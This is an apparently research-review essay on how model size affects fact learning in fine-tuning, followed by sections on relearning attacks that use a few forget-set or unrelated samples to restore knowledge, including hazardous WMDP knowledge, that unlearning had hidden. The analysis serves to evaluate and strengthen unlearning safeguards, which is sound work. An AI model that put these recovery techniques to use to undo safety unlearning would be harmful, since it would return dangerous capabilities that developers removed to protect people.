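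The target was the accuracy of the same model before training when a search system found relevant passages and put them in its prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Accuracy after training rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens *D*:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \ln D$$

Setting this equal to the retrieval accuracy *R* and solving for *D* gives the number of tokens at which training matches retrieval:

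$$D^{*} = e^{(R - a)/b}$$

Han and colleagues report *D*\* as a multiple of the original text. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, with training compute measured as the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model size | Synthetic tokens needed, as a multiple of the original | Approximate tokens | Training compute, 1.7B model = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 813 | 1,420 million | 1.00 |
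| 4B | 177 | 310 million | 0.51 |
| 8B | 142 | 250 million | 0.82 |
| 14B | 102 | 180 million | 1.03 |

The 14B model needs about an eighth as much text as the 1.7B model. A power law fitted to all four sizes has an exponent of about −0.95, close to the −1 that the news experiment suggests. But most of the drop is between the 1.7B and 4B models. Excluding the 1.7B model changes the exponent to about −0.44, so each doubling of size from 4B to 14B reduces the text needed by about a quarter.

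These multiples are extrapolations. The runs for the four model sizes used up to 88 million synthetic tokens, about 50 times the original text, and if the fitted curves are right, none of the models reached its target within that range. The largest amount tested would have to be doubled to match the estimate for the 14B model and multiplied by about 16 for the 1.7B model. Small errors in the curve become large errors in *D*\* because *D*\* depends exponentially on the gap to the target. For example, if each doubling of the text added two points of accuracy, misjudging the gap by two points would double or halve the estimated number of tokens. The 813 figure is therefore much less certain than the ranking of the models.

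The target also differs between models, because each must match its own retrieval score. If larger models make better use of retrieved passages, their targets are higher, and the table understates their advantage. A larger model might instead start closer to its target because it is better at guessing from the answer options, or because it already knew some of the stories. QuALITY came out in 2022, so parts of it could have been in the pretraining data of the Qwen3 models, released in 2025.

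The compute column shows no steady benefit from size. Training the 14B model to its target takes about as much computation as training the 1.7B model, and the 4B model needs the least. The comparison changes if it includes the computation used to write the training text. Han and colleagues estimate the total as 2*MD* + 6*ND* operations, where *M* is the size of the model that writes the text, *N* the size of the model in training and *D* the number of tokens. With a 70B writer, generating each token takes more computation than training any of the four models on it, and the total for the 1.7B model is about five times the total for the 14B model. Whether a larger model is more efficient to teach depends on whether text or computation is scarcer.

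All four models learned from the same 265 stories, and the extra synthetic tokens only reworded them. The result is therefore about how many exposures to the same facts a model needs, and it agrees in direction with the finding that larger models need fewer exposures when they learn from scratch. It doesn't show that a larger model would need fewer stories. The details of one invented plot can't be worked out from another, so every model would need some text about each story it had to answer questions on.

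### Does size help recitation more than use?

None of these three studies of Qwen models compares reciting facts with using them at several model sizes. Jan and colleagues asked only reworded questions when comparing sizes, while Park and colleagues asked about consequences and Han and colleagues tested story comprehension. Only Di Gennaro and colleagues measured both recitation and use in the same models. Their TOFU experiment tested four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the original questions and on paraphrases.

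Di Gennaro and colleagues' exponents of 0.269 and 0.111 mean that a model ten times larger scores about 1.9 times as high on the original questions and 1.3 times as high on the paraphrases. They conclude that size strengthens word-for-word reproduction more than recall when the question is reworded. This is a reasonable description of final scores, but one score per model after a single round of fine-tuning doesn't measure learning speed.

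The fit also can't extend to a 70B model, because multiplying the 7B model's score on the original questions by 1.9 would take it past the maximum of 1. That maximum probably makes the first exponent too small, since it may have kept the 7B model's score from reflecting how well the model had learned. The real gap between the exponents for recitation and recall under rewording may therefore be larger than the measured one.

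A bigger difficulty is that the larger models had higher scores before they learned anything. The scores measure shared wording, so a model earns some credit by repeating the words of the question or writing in the expected style. Di Gennaro and colleagues published these starting scores:

| Test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.198 | 0.193 | 0.384 | 0.425 |
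| Paraphrased questions | 0.198 | 0.167 | 0.362 | 0.405 |

They present the table as a reference point so that readers will attribute the later trends to additional memorization from fine-tuning. But their method fits the score after fine-tuning, which includes the starting score. Fitting the same kind of power law to the starting scores gives exponents of about 0.33 for the original questions and 0.32 for the paraphrases, both higher than after fine-tuning. So a positive exponent after fine-tuning is not enough to show that larger models learned more.

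The gain from fine-tuning is a better guide. On the original questions, the 7B model clearly gained more. If it ended near 1, the fitted curve puts the 0.5B model at about 0.5, so the 7B model gained between 0.5 and 0.6 and the 0.5B model about 0.3. On the paraphrases, the curve puts the 0.5B model at about 75 percent of the 7B model's final score. Because the 7B model started 0.207 higher, it gained more only if it finished above roughly 0.81. If it finished at 0.7, for instance, it gained 0.30 and the 0.5B model gained 0.32. The exponent alone therefore doesn't establish that size helped with paraphrased questions.

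The other studies make it unlikely that size has no benefit at all. The experiment on recent events also used reworded questions, and the 72B model gained 20 points more than the 3B model after question-answer training. The fitted exponent in that experiment was 0.16, not far from the 0.111 for TOFU paraphrases, though the two studies used different scores and model size ranges. In the news and story experiments, size also helped with questions that went beyond the training text, provided the training data were suitable.

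Larger models seem to gain more in recitation than in use, but the direct evidence is a single study of one model family, with no model above 7B. We don't yet know whether larger models also need proportionally fewer exposures for recitation than for use. Finding out would take learning curves for both tests, at several model sizes, on facts that none of the models knew. Tirumala and colleagues measured such curves for memorization in models trained from scratch, but none of the fine-tuning studies here reports, for both tests, how many exposures models needed to reach a fixed score.

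It is even harder to compare how well models of different sizes use new facts beyond answering reworded questions. Jan and colleagues wrote a second set of 126 questions that required using a fact in a broader context. For example, to test the fact that India beat South Africa by seven runs in the 2024 cricket final, they asked for a list of teams that had narrowly lost recent finals. Averaged over the five models they tested, accuracy after question-answer training fell from 53 percent on the direct questions to 24 percent on these. Some of that drop may not reflect how well the models learned the new facts, since listing the teams also requires knowing about earlier finals. Larger models probably know more about those, so they would have an advantage even if they had learned the new fact no better. Jan and colleagues state that larger models improved on the broader questions and that even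 the largest remained well below its direct score, but they published scores by size only for the direct questions.

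## Why larger models learn a fact from fewer repetitions

The fine-tuning studies found that larger models usually learn more from the same material, but they don't establish why. A larger model may lose less of each fact between exposures, have more room to store facts, or have more existing knowledge to connect a new fact to. Part of the difference may come from training settings rather than size. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from models trained from scratch, so it's unclear whether each one applies to fine-tuning.

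### Losing a fact between exposures

A model stores everything it learns in the same weights. After an update that teaches a rare fact, hundreds of updates from other text may follow before the fact comes up again, and many of them change the same weights, which researchers call interference. If the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, it starts from nothing each time. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models lose less between exposures.

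They began with a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It had to learn 32 tasks at once, some common and some rare, with a limited number of internal units, its width. Each task is made up of features, and the value of learning a feature is

$$u = \pi \lambda$$

where *π* is the share of the training data that belongs to the task and *λ* is the amount of error that the feature removes. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network with *N* units learns the *N* features with the highest *u*. Suppose a feature removes one unit of error in a task that makes up 1 percent of the data, so *u* is 0.01. It loses its place to a feature that removes only 0.1 units of error in a task that makes up 20 percent, where *u* is 0.02. A narrow network therefore learns the finer details of common tasks before the basics of rare ones, even though it could learn any of the tasks alone.

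The smallest case shows how the forgetting works. One unit receives updates from a common task and a rare one, and the angle *θ* measures how far the unit has turned toward the rare task. After *G* updates on the common task, the angle has shrunk to about

$$\theta_G \approx \theta_0\, e^{-2\eta G}$$

where *η* is the learning rate. With *η* = 0.001, the unit keeps 88 percent of the angle after 64 common updates and 8 percent after 1,280. A network with two units can give one to each task, and the rare task then survives. Width also helps because common tasks produce weaker updates once the network has learned them well. Under the bound that Huang and colleagues derive, cutting the remaining error on common tasks to a quarter halves the largest update they can cause.

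A rare task might fail simply because it has too few examples, so Huang and colleagues kept the number of examples constant and changed only their spacing. In this matched-frequency experiment, they withheld the rarest task for *G* steps and then put all the missed examples into a single batch. The number of examples in that batch is

$$m = G \times B \times \rho$$

where *B* is the batch size, 512, and *ρ* is the task's normal share of the data, about 0.0006. A gap of 64 steps gives about 20 examples and a gap of 1,280 gives about 390, but the total over the whole run is the same. Longer gaps reduced what the networks retained at every width from 32 to 256 units, and the drop was much steeper in the narrow ones. Narrow networks learned something from each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next. Wider networks kept part of it and built on it.

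Huang and colleagues then checked the result in language models, using the open OLMo training software. They trained five models, labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, with actual sizes from 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted invented tasks into this text, based on 100 random words that were each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to say whether the first word of a pair had the smaller number. In a separate task, it had to add the two numbers and keep only the last two digits of the sum. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing. The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

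The larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where the smaller ones failed, and they could also answer pairs they had not seen in training. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave worse results on the comparison task than inserting one example in every batch. Larger models also kept more of what they learned from each insertion.

The researchers also tested for interference directly by measuring how closely updates from ordinary text lined up with the direction that matters for the comparison task, in the neurons most important for that task. On this measure, where zero means no relation, the average was 0.10 in the 20M model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the 1B model, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary text therefore kept disturbing what the small model had learned about the task but had little effect on what the large model had learned.

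None of these experiments taught facts. Each comparison between two words helps a model learn the order of all 100, but learning one person's birth date doesn't help it learn another's. Huang and colleagues also go further than claiming that larger models learn faster. They claim that a small model can't learn some rare tasks from a given mixture of data however long it trains. Only their retention results bear on the number of exposures, and these are consistent with Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models retain more of a batch after training on other text.

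In fine-tuning, the gaps between repetitions of a fact are usually much shorter than in pretraining. If a run contains only the new facts, each fact appears once per pass. For the 4,000 questions about invented authors, one pass took 125 steps. The competing updates come from the other new facts rather than from ordinary text, and they are strong because the model still makes large errors on all the new facts. Interference should therefore still occur, and the advantage of larger models should grow with the number of facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell when it had more facts to learn, which fits the idea that new facts compete.

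### Room to store the facts

A larger model can also store more information. Researchers measure this capacity in bits, where one bit can distinguish between two equally likely options. Choosing one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained models of many sizes on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

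The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. The wording of most of the biographies varied between exposures, and Allen-Zhu and Li say the stored facts can be retrieved through ordinary questions, so the measurements reflect usable knowledge rather than recitation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, including 3.6 for GPT-style models.

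Based on these numbers, a larger model could need fewer repetitions because it has to store fewer bits per parameter. Suppose the training data contain 150 million bits of facts. A model with 100 million parameters has to store 1.5 bits per parameter, which takes more than 100 exposures to each fact. A model with 200 million parameters has to store only 0.75 bits per parameter, which it can do within 100 exposures. This explanation applies only when the facts come close to filling the smaller model.

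In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on similar invented biographies, but made some people appear far more often than others. Even after sufficient training, small models failed on facts below a certain frequency, and that threshold was lower for larger models. Pan and colleagues explain this by comparing training to compression. In their account, a model with limited room reduces its loss most by storing whatever comes up most often. Fine-tuning changes which facts come up most often, because facts that were absent from the pretraining data now make up most or all of the training text.

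Fine-tuned facts also need very little storage capacity. For example, 1,000 invented people with the attributes that Allen-Zhu and Li used would have five independent facts each, because the employer determines the place of work.

| Item | Possible values | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
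| Which names are in use | 1,000 out of 160 million | 17.3 |
| Total | | about 64 |

The 5,000 facts therefore take up about 64,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits, about 31,000 times as much. At 1 bit per parameter, the figure is about 16,000 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when seven of every eight training tokens carried no useful knowledge, the capacity for useful facts after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. The same reduction would leave the 1B model with 50 million bits, still nearly 800 times what the 5,000 facts require.

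Pretraining may already have filled the 1B model's capacity, but even then the new facts would displace only about one part in 31,000 of its contents. LoRA fine-tuning has less room because it trains only its added weights. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test whether those weights store facts as efficiently as the rest, but if they do, ten million of them would still hold 20 million bits. Both a 1B and a 70B model therefore have far more room than they need for a few thousand facts, so capacity alone can't explain why the 70B model would learn them in fewer exposures.

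### What the model already knows

To learn that an invented engineer finished a lighthouse in 1911, a model only has to connect things it already knows, such as what a lighthouse is and that buildings have completion dates. Larger models know more entities and relations, so they may have more to connect a new fact to. Gekhman and colleagues found that models are slower to learn facts that don't fit what they already know. This is consistent with the explanation, though it concerns the content of the facts rather than the size of the model.

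Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people and tested it on sentences with wording it had not seen for that person. Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned which answers were common, such as which universities appear in biographies, without connecting them to anyone. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the best level possible from knowing these overall statistics but nothing about any individual. Finally, it began to connect people with their attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

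During the plateau, the model was learning how to look facts up. Transformers use attention to pass information between positions in a text. To predict where someone was born, the model has to attend to the person's name, and until it does, most of the error signal doesn't reach the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a fresh model with attention patterns copied from a partly trained one. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.

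A pretrained model already has these lookup patterns, which helps explain why fine-tuning can teach a fact in fewer exposures than pretraining, but not why larger models need fewer exposures than smaller ones. Zucchet and colleagues found that models of 44, 163 and 400 million parameters all went through the same phases, and that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. These models are tiny by current standards, so larger ones could still differ. Prior training and size may also reinforce each other, as they did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with frozen attention, though that experiment used random strings, which involve no knowledge of the world.

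Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned their model on people it had never seen. Within a few hundred steps, its recall of the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on more new people made the damage worse. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse. Part of the problem was that the model had been giving confident wrong answers about people it hadn't seen, which took many steps to correct.

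The model was unlikely to have been full when the collapse happened. Given the number of possible values for each attribute, storing the attributes of all 64,000 people takes about 3.8 million bits, less than a tenth of what 44 million parameters could hold at 1 bit each. The practical limit was probably lower, since the model saw each person only about 32 times. Interference therefore seems a better explanation than limited capacity, with new facts overwriting old ones because they used the same weights. Attention patterns stayed stable during the collapse, and a simple network without attention behaved similarly, so Zucchet and colleagues place the damage in the feed-forward layers, which store the associations.

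Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original training caused no such collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. But the original training had included these facts as well as the names, so this result doesn't show that a familiar name makes an unfamiliar fact easier to learn. Testing that would require teaching one model new facts about people who appeared in its training data and comparable facts about people who didn't.

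Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* that text closer to a model's existing knowledge may be easier for it to learn from. In their method, a model reads a document, comes up with ways to study it, such as timelines or quizzes, and uses them to write training text. An 8B Llama model correctly answered 66 percent of questions about obscure Wikipedia facts after training on text it had written itself, and 62 percent after training on text written by a 70B model. This is one comparison with a four-point difference, so another explanation is quite possible.

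The same experiment also compares an 8B model with a 70B model, but their starting scores make the comparison hard to interpret. The 8B model started at 7 percent, while the table lists the 70B model at 76 percent before training and 77 percent after training on its own text, which would mean the larger model learned almost nothing. But in the same paper, a 405B Llama model scored only 17 percent on the full benchmark from which these questions come, so the 76 percent may be an error or come from a different kind of test. The 70B model's final score is higher than the 8B model's, but there is no reliable way to tell how much of it came from training.

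### Learning rate and batch size

Training settings can also make a model seem to learn faster or slower than it would under other settings. Suppose that each exposure closes 5 percent of the remaining gap between a model's current answer and the correct one. Closing 90 percent of the original gap then takes 45 exposures. If doubling the learning rate doubles the share closed each time, the same model needs only 22. A study that gave a large model a better-suited learning rate than a small one could therefore report a twofold advantage that came entirely from the learning rate. Raising the rate helps only up to a point, because large updates can overshoot the correct answer and damage the model's other abilities.

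Lin and colleagues saw both effects. They first fine-tuned the 8B model at a low learning rate on material from the articles that contained the answers to their test questions. When they added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, the model recalled far fewer of the tested facts. They suspected that the low rate kept the model from making enough room for new facts, so they raised it thirtyfold and mixed in more ordinary pretraining text. The higher rate damaged the model's existing abilities, and the ordinary text helped restore them.

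Every run in this series included 5,000 steps on the target articles, while the amount of other text increased from run to run. Recall of the target facts was poor in the runs with little other text and returned to its original level in the runs with the most. Lin and colleagues changed the learning rate and the data together, so the effect of the learning rate alone is unknown.

The recovery is also hard to explain with a simple version of the interference account, in which more unrelated text between exposures should cause more forgetting. Lin and colleagues say they don't know why the extra text helped. Their weaker models still gave sensible but wrong answers, such as naming Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had won in another year, so a general loss of ability doesn't fully explain the low scores.

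A fair comparison across model sizes requires, among other things, a good learning rate for each model. Zucchet and colleagues tried five rates for each size, kept the best, and found that size had little effect on the plateau. Allen-Zhu and Li describe their rates as moderately tuned. Huang and colleagues used the same starting rate for all five OLMo models, so part of the difference they measured could arise because that rate suited some sizes better than others. Common training methods adjust each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate, so at the same rate a model with more weights can change its output more in one step. This could make large models look faster, or make them unstable if the rate is too high. The settings Lin and colleagues published are for the 8B model, so it is unclear whether the 70B model had its own rate.

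Batch size creates a similar problem because it changes how many updates a model gets from the same exposures, and the best learning rate usually changes with it. Model design matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that after 100 exposures per fact, Llama and Mistral designs stored about 1.3 times less than a GPT-2 design, even with the best learning rates they could find. The gap had nearly closed after 1,000 exposures. Comparing models from different families can therefore confuse the effect of design with the effect of size, especially when exposures are few, as they often are in fine-tuning.

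Differences in learning rate are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorized faster in pretraining even at the same learning rate. A fine-tuning study could check this for new facts by finding the best learning rate for each model size before comparing the models.

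## How a few samples bring back unlearned knowledge

In the experiments so far, models mostly had to learn facts they did not have, so each fact had to appear in the training text. Relearning can work differently if unlearning left residual knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning on a few forget-set samples can then undo the change that hides this knowledge, which also brings back answers that are not in the samples. If no knowledge is left, fine-tuning can teach the model only what the samples contain.

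Suppose a developer unlearns 1,000 unrelated facts and an attacker has samples covering 50 of them. If unlearning erased the facts, learning the samples perfectly restores only those 50, or 5 percent. If unlearning only hid the facts, and learning the samples also uncovers 80 percent of the other 950, the model ends up with 810. To get the same result from a model that had lost the facts, an attacker would need samples covering all 810. Whether any of the knowledge remains can therefore matter much more than how fast the model learns.

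In this example, held-out recovery is 80 percent for hidden facts and zero for missing ones. Accuracy on the whole forget set separates the two cases less clearly because it includes the samples the attacker supplied. With samples for 700 of the 1,000 facts, even a model that had lost all of them would score 70 percent by learning those samples.

### Testing whether facts are hidden or gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the weights would look no different, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. In notation,

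$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the trained weights, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger use an attack to estimate how much unlearned information remains in a model's weights, because measuring it directly would mean training many models on different versions of history. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another, unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two parts. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on one part and tests it on the other. If the held-out answers return, they must have come from the weights, because the fine-tuning samples don't contain them.

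Each of their datasets had five groups of 157 questions. They fine-tuned on four groups, 628 questions in all, held out the fifth, and averaged the results over two choices of held-out group. Three datasets covered things the models had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a general-knowledge test called MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth contained random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the models by fine-tuning.

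Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes forget-set text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. All three used plain prose for unlearning, while the tests used four-choice questions, so a model could not appear to have unlearned the facts just by losing the ability to answer one question format.

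They report the result as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, among unlearning runs that lowered retain-set accuracy by no more than 5 percent. On the event years, fine-tuning brought forget-set accuracy back to a high level even after Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until retain-set accuracy fell to 25 percent.

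The recovery rate makes recovery look somewhat larger than it is, because guessing among four options already scores about 25 percent. As a control in the same paper, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birth years and fine-tuned it on four of the groups. Its best score on the fifth was 31.2 percent. Suppose an original model scores 90 percent, an unlearned one 79 percent after fine-tuning, and a control like this one 31 percent. The recovery rate is 79/90, or 88 percent, but the unlearned model has regained only 48 of the 59 points between the control and the original, or 81 percent. Most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

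The same correction changes how to interpret the birth-year results. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35 percent. If the original model scored between 90 and 100 percent, a model with no knowledge of the birth years would have a recovery rate of 31 to 35 percent. By this test, those two methods removed nearly all knowledge of the birth years.

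Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make the facts easier to erase, but they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, overstate how durable unlearning would be for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

To check that the attack can recover well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 percent correctly. Then they froze that half and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birth years in the forget set but stayed at 82 percent on other birth years, so unlearning had hidden particular people's birth years rather than birth years in general.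 The fine-tuning attack raised accuracy on the forget set to 83 percent.

A low recovery rate still doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering 628 of them might not expose any others. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. Deeb and Roger designed the attack, which uses far more than a few samples, to test whether knowledge remains, not to find the smallest number of samples that brings it back.

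### How training on one fact restores another

Hu and colleagues studied smaller amounts of text that don't contain the answers. To explain the effect, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long lists of common English first names until it had memorized them. Some of the lists repeatedly included the pair "Anthony Mark". They then made the model unlearn those lists until it never produced the pair. For relearning, they used the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared. They tested the model on 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted a success when it produced the pair.

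| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once in the original training | Pair appeared 3 times | Pair appeared 5 times | Pair appeared 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The method had lowered the probability of every name in the forget set, but it had not broken the link between "Anthony" and "Mark". As relearning made "Anthony" more likely, the loss on "Mark" also fell, although the model was not training on it. The table also shows that recovery depended on how strongly the model had learned the link. Seventeen steps brought back a pair the model had seen seven times but had no effect on one it had seen once.

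Relearning worked best when the new text had something in common with the forgotten text. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, and lists of English women's names restored it in 20 percent. Gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each restored it in 9 percent. Without relearning, no test restored the pair. Even unrelated text had a small effect, which suggests that part of what unlearning does is easy to disturb.

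Hu and colleagues found the same thing with more realistic facts. They unlearned 200 TOFU questions about ten invented authors from Phi-1.5, then chose one book by each author and left every question that mentioned it out of the relearning data. When the unlearning had been light, relearning on questions about the authors' other work let the model name the missing books in more than 70 percent of cases. The titles are invented, so a model without residual knowledge could hardly have guessed them. Recovery was lower after heavier unlearning, and success on TOFU dropped after 40 steps of relearning.

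The test for hazardous knowledge used WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model rated each answer from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Three unlearning methods lowered its average to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning on general public text that did not contain the answers raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. The three unlearned models each regained 83 to 85 percent of the points they had lost.

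This is weaker evidence of held-out recovery than the book titles. The judge rated how relevant the answers were, and the unlearned model had produced badly garbled text, so some of the gain may come from restored fluency. Hu and colleagues did not put a filtered model through the same relearning, which would have shown how much. They also found that the effect depended on the unlearning method and the test. After RMU, relearning easily restored answers to multiple-choice questions but not sentence completions. The same model could therefore look fully recovered or still safe, depending on the test.

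### Forget-set samples, retain-set samples and unrelated text

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared how much unlearned knowledge different kinds of fine-tuning data restore. They unlearned computer code and abstracts of scientific papers from the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B in 100 successive rounds, which lowered accuracy on this forget set from 78.9 percent to zero. They then fine-tuned copies of the unlearned model on samples from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text, in amounts from a tenth of the forget set's size to its full size.

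| Amount of relearning data, relative to the forget set | Forget-set samples | Retain-set samples | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The numbers are accuracy on the forget set, in percent. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set restored more accuracy than fine-tuning on six times as much unrelated text. It must also have restored knowledge that wasn't in that tenth. If accuracy is an average over the whole forget set, then even a model that got everything in that tenth right had to score about 64 percent on the other nine tenths to reach 67.3.

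That does not mean the model regained 64 percent of its specific knowledge, because this unlearning method had ruined the model in general. In a slightly gentler run of the same kind, retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5 to 6.2 percent, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 39.6 percent to zero. Such a model must recover its general command of text before it can show that it knows anything. Training on unrelated text alone eventually brought forget-set accuracy to 65.7 percent, about what the original model scored on the retain set, so much of the recovery may be general ability. The comparison lacks a control that never trained on the forget set, which would be needed to separate general ability from specific knowledge.

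The opposite mistake is to assume that unlearning succeeded because the lost knowledge can't be restored. With a higher learning rate, 100 rounds of the same method left accuracy at 0 percent, and even training on the full forget set raised it only to 2.1 percent. But the model had lost nearly everything else too. Its score on a test of everyday reasoning with five options per question fell from 73.1 to 19.3 percent, which is no better than guessing. Xu, Yue and colleagues therefore classify unlearning by whether forget-set performance can return and whether retain-set performance collapses. Developers want forget-set performance to be lost permanently without a collapse on the retain set.

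They found only one candidate for this outcome, which combined gradient difference with a technique that changes only the most influential weights. In Yi-6B it lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 37.8 percent, and relearning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9 percent. In a separate run, relearning on unrelated text raised it from 27.8 to 31.5 percent. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because neither attack used any forget-set samples, which had worked much better in the other comparison. The unlearning also lowered retain-set accuracy by 10 to 14 points.

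Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, restored unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on the retain set alone. They used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set, so they could compare each unlearned model with one that had never seen the forgotten images. Their forget set held 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They chose unusual images, such as airplanes that don't look much like other airplanes, because a model can classify typical images correctly without having seen them, which would have made the test meaningless.

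After unlearning, several methods had about 50 percent accuracy on the forgotten images, close to the retrained model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the retain set, which contained no forgotten images. The accuracy of several unlearned models on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100 percent, while the retrained model's stayed just below 50. Adding 10 or 100 forgotten images to the fine-tuning data changed the retrained model's accuracy on the rest only slightly. Since all the models were fine-tuned on the same images, the difference must come from what unlearning left in the weights.

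This attack needed no forget-set samples, but it used ten passes over the 49,500 retain-set images, or 495,000 exposures. When the researchers replaced the retain images with test images that the model had not trained on, the forgotten images came back less strongly. The effect therefore depends partly on data that the model trained on alongside the forget set. An attacker is unlikely to have all the rest of a large language model's pretraining text, so the result may not carry over directly. It does show that counting only forget-set samples can understate how much knowledge remains in a model.

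### Unlearning methods built to resist relearning

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for something that predicts whether an unlearned model will recover its knowledge. They measured the distance between the original and unlearned weights (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Methods that fine-tuning could easily reverse had barely moved the weights. They also tested models made by mixing the two sets of weights in varying proportions. For the easily reversed methods, accuracy stayed high at every proportion, so the unlearned model was still in much the same region as the original. When they mixed the original with the retrained model, the mixtures had very low accuracy.

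They then designed methods to move the weights further. The simplest adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Another directly rewards the model for moving away from its original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. TAR, an existing technique designed to make language-model safeguards resist fine-tuning, added no protection in these image classifiers.

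*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar idea, repeatedly blending a model's weights with freshly drawn random ones. If each round kept 90 percent of the current weights, about 35 percent of the original values would remain after 10 rounds and half a percent after 50. After enough rounds the model would be like an untrained one, so such a method has to stop early or restore the wanted abilities as it goes.

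As its title states, that method aims to delay relearning, which is different from removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps or samples a model needs to recover has no clear meaning without a baseline, since recovery may be slow because the facts are gone or because something is slowing the fine-tuning. They tested this on RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make the model harder to fine-tune. After a wider search for training settings, they fine-tuned the protected model to the same held-out accuracy as the fine-tuned original. A delay measured with one fine-tuning recipe can disappear when the attacker tries another, although it still slows attackers who don't.

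*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim of lasting removal in language models. Many methods raise the loss on the forget set, and because that loss has no upper limit, long unlearning runs can wreck the model. The paper's method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget-set questions and to keep its original outputs on the retain set. It measures the difference between the actual and desired outputs with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a fixed maximum.

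This choice changes how hard the training pushes at the start. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total push on the model's output scores is

$$2(1-q) \quad \text{for the usual loss}, \qquad q(1-q)\,\ln\frac{1+q}{q} \quad \text{for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.}$$

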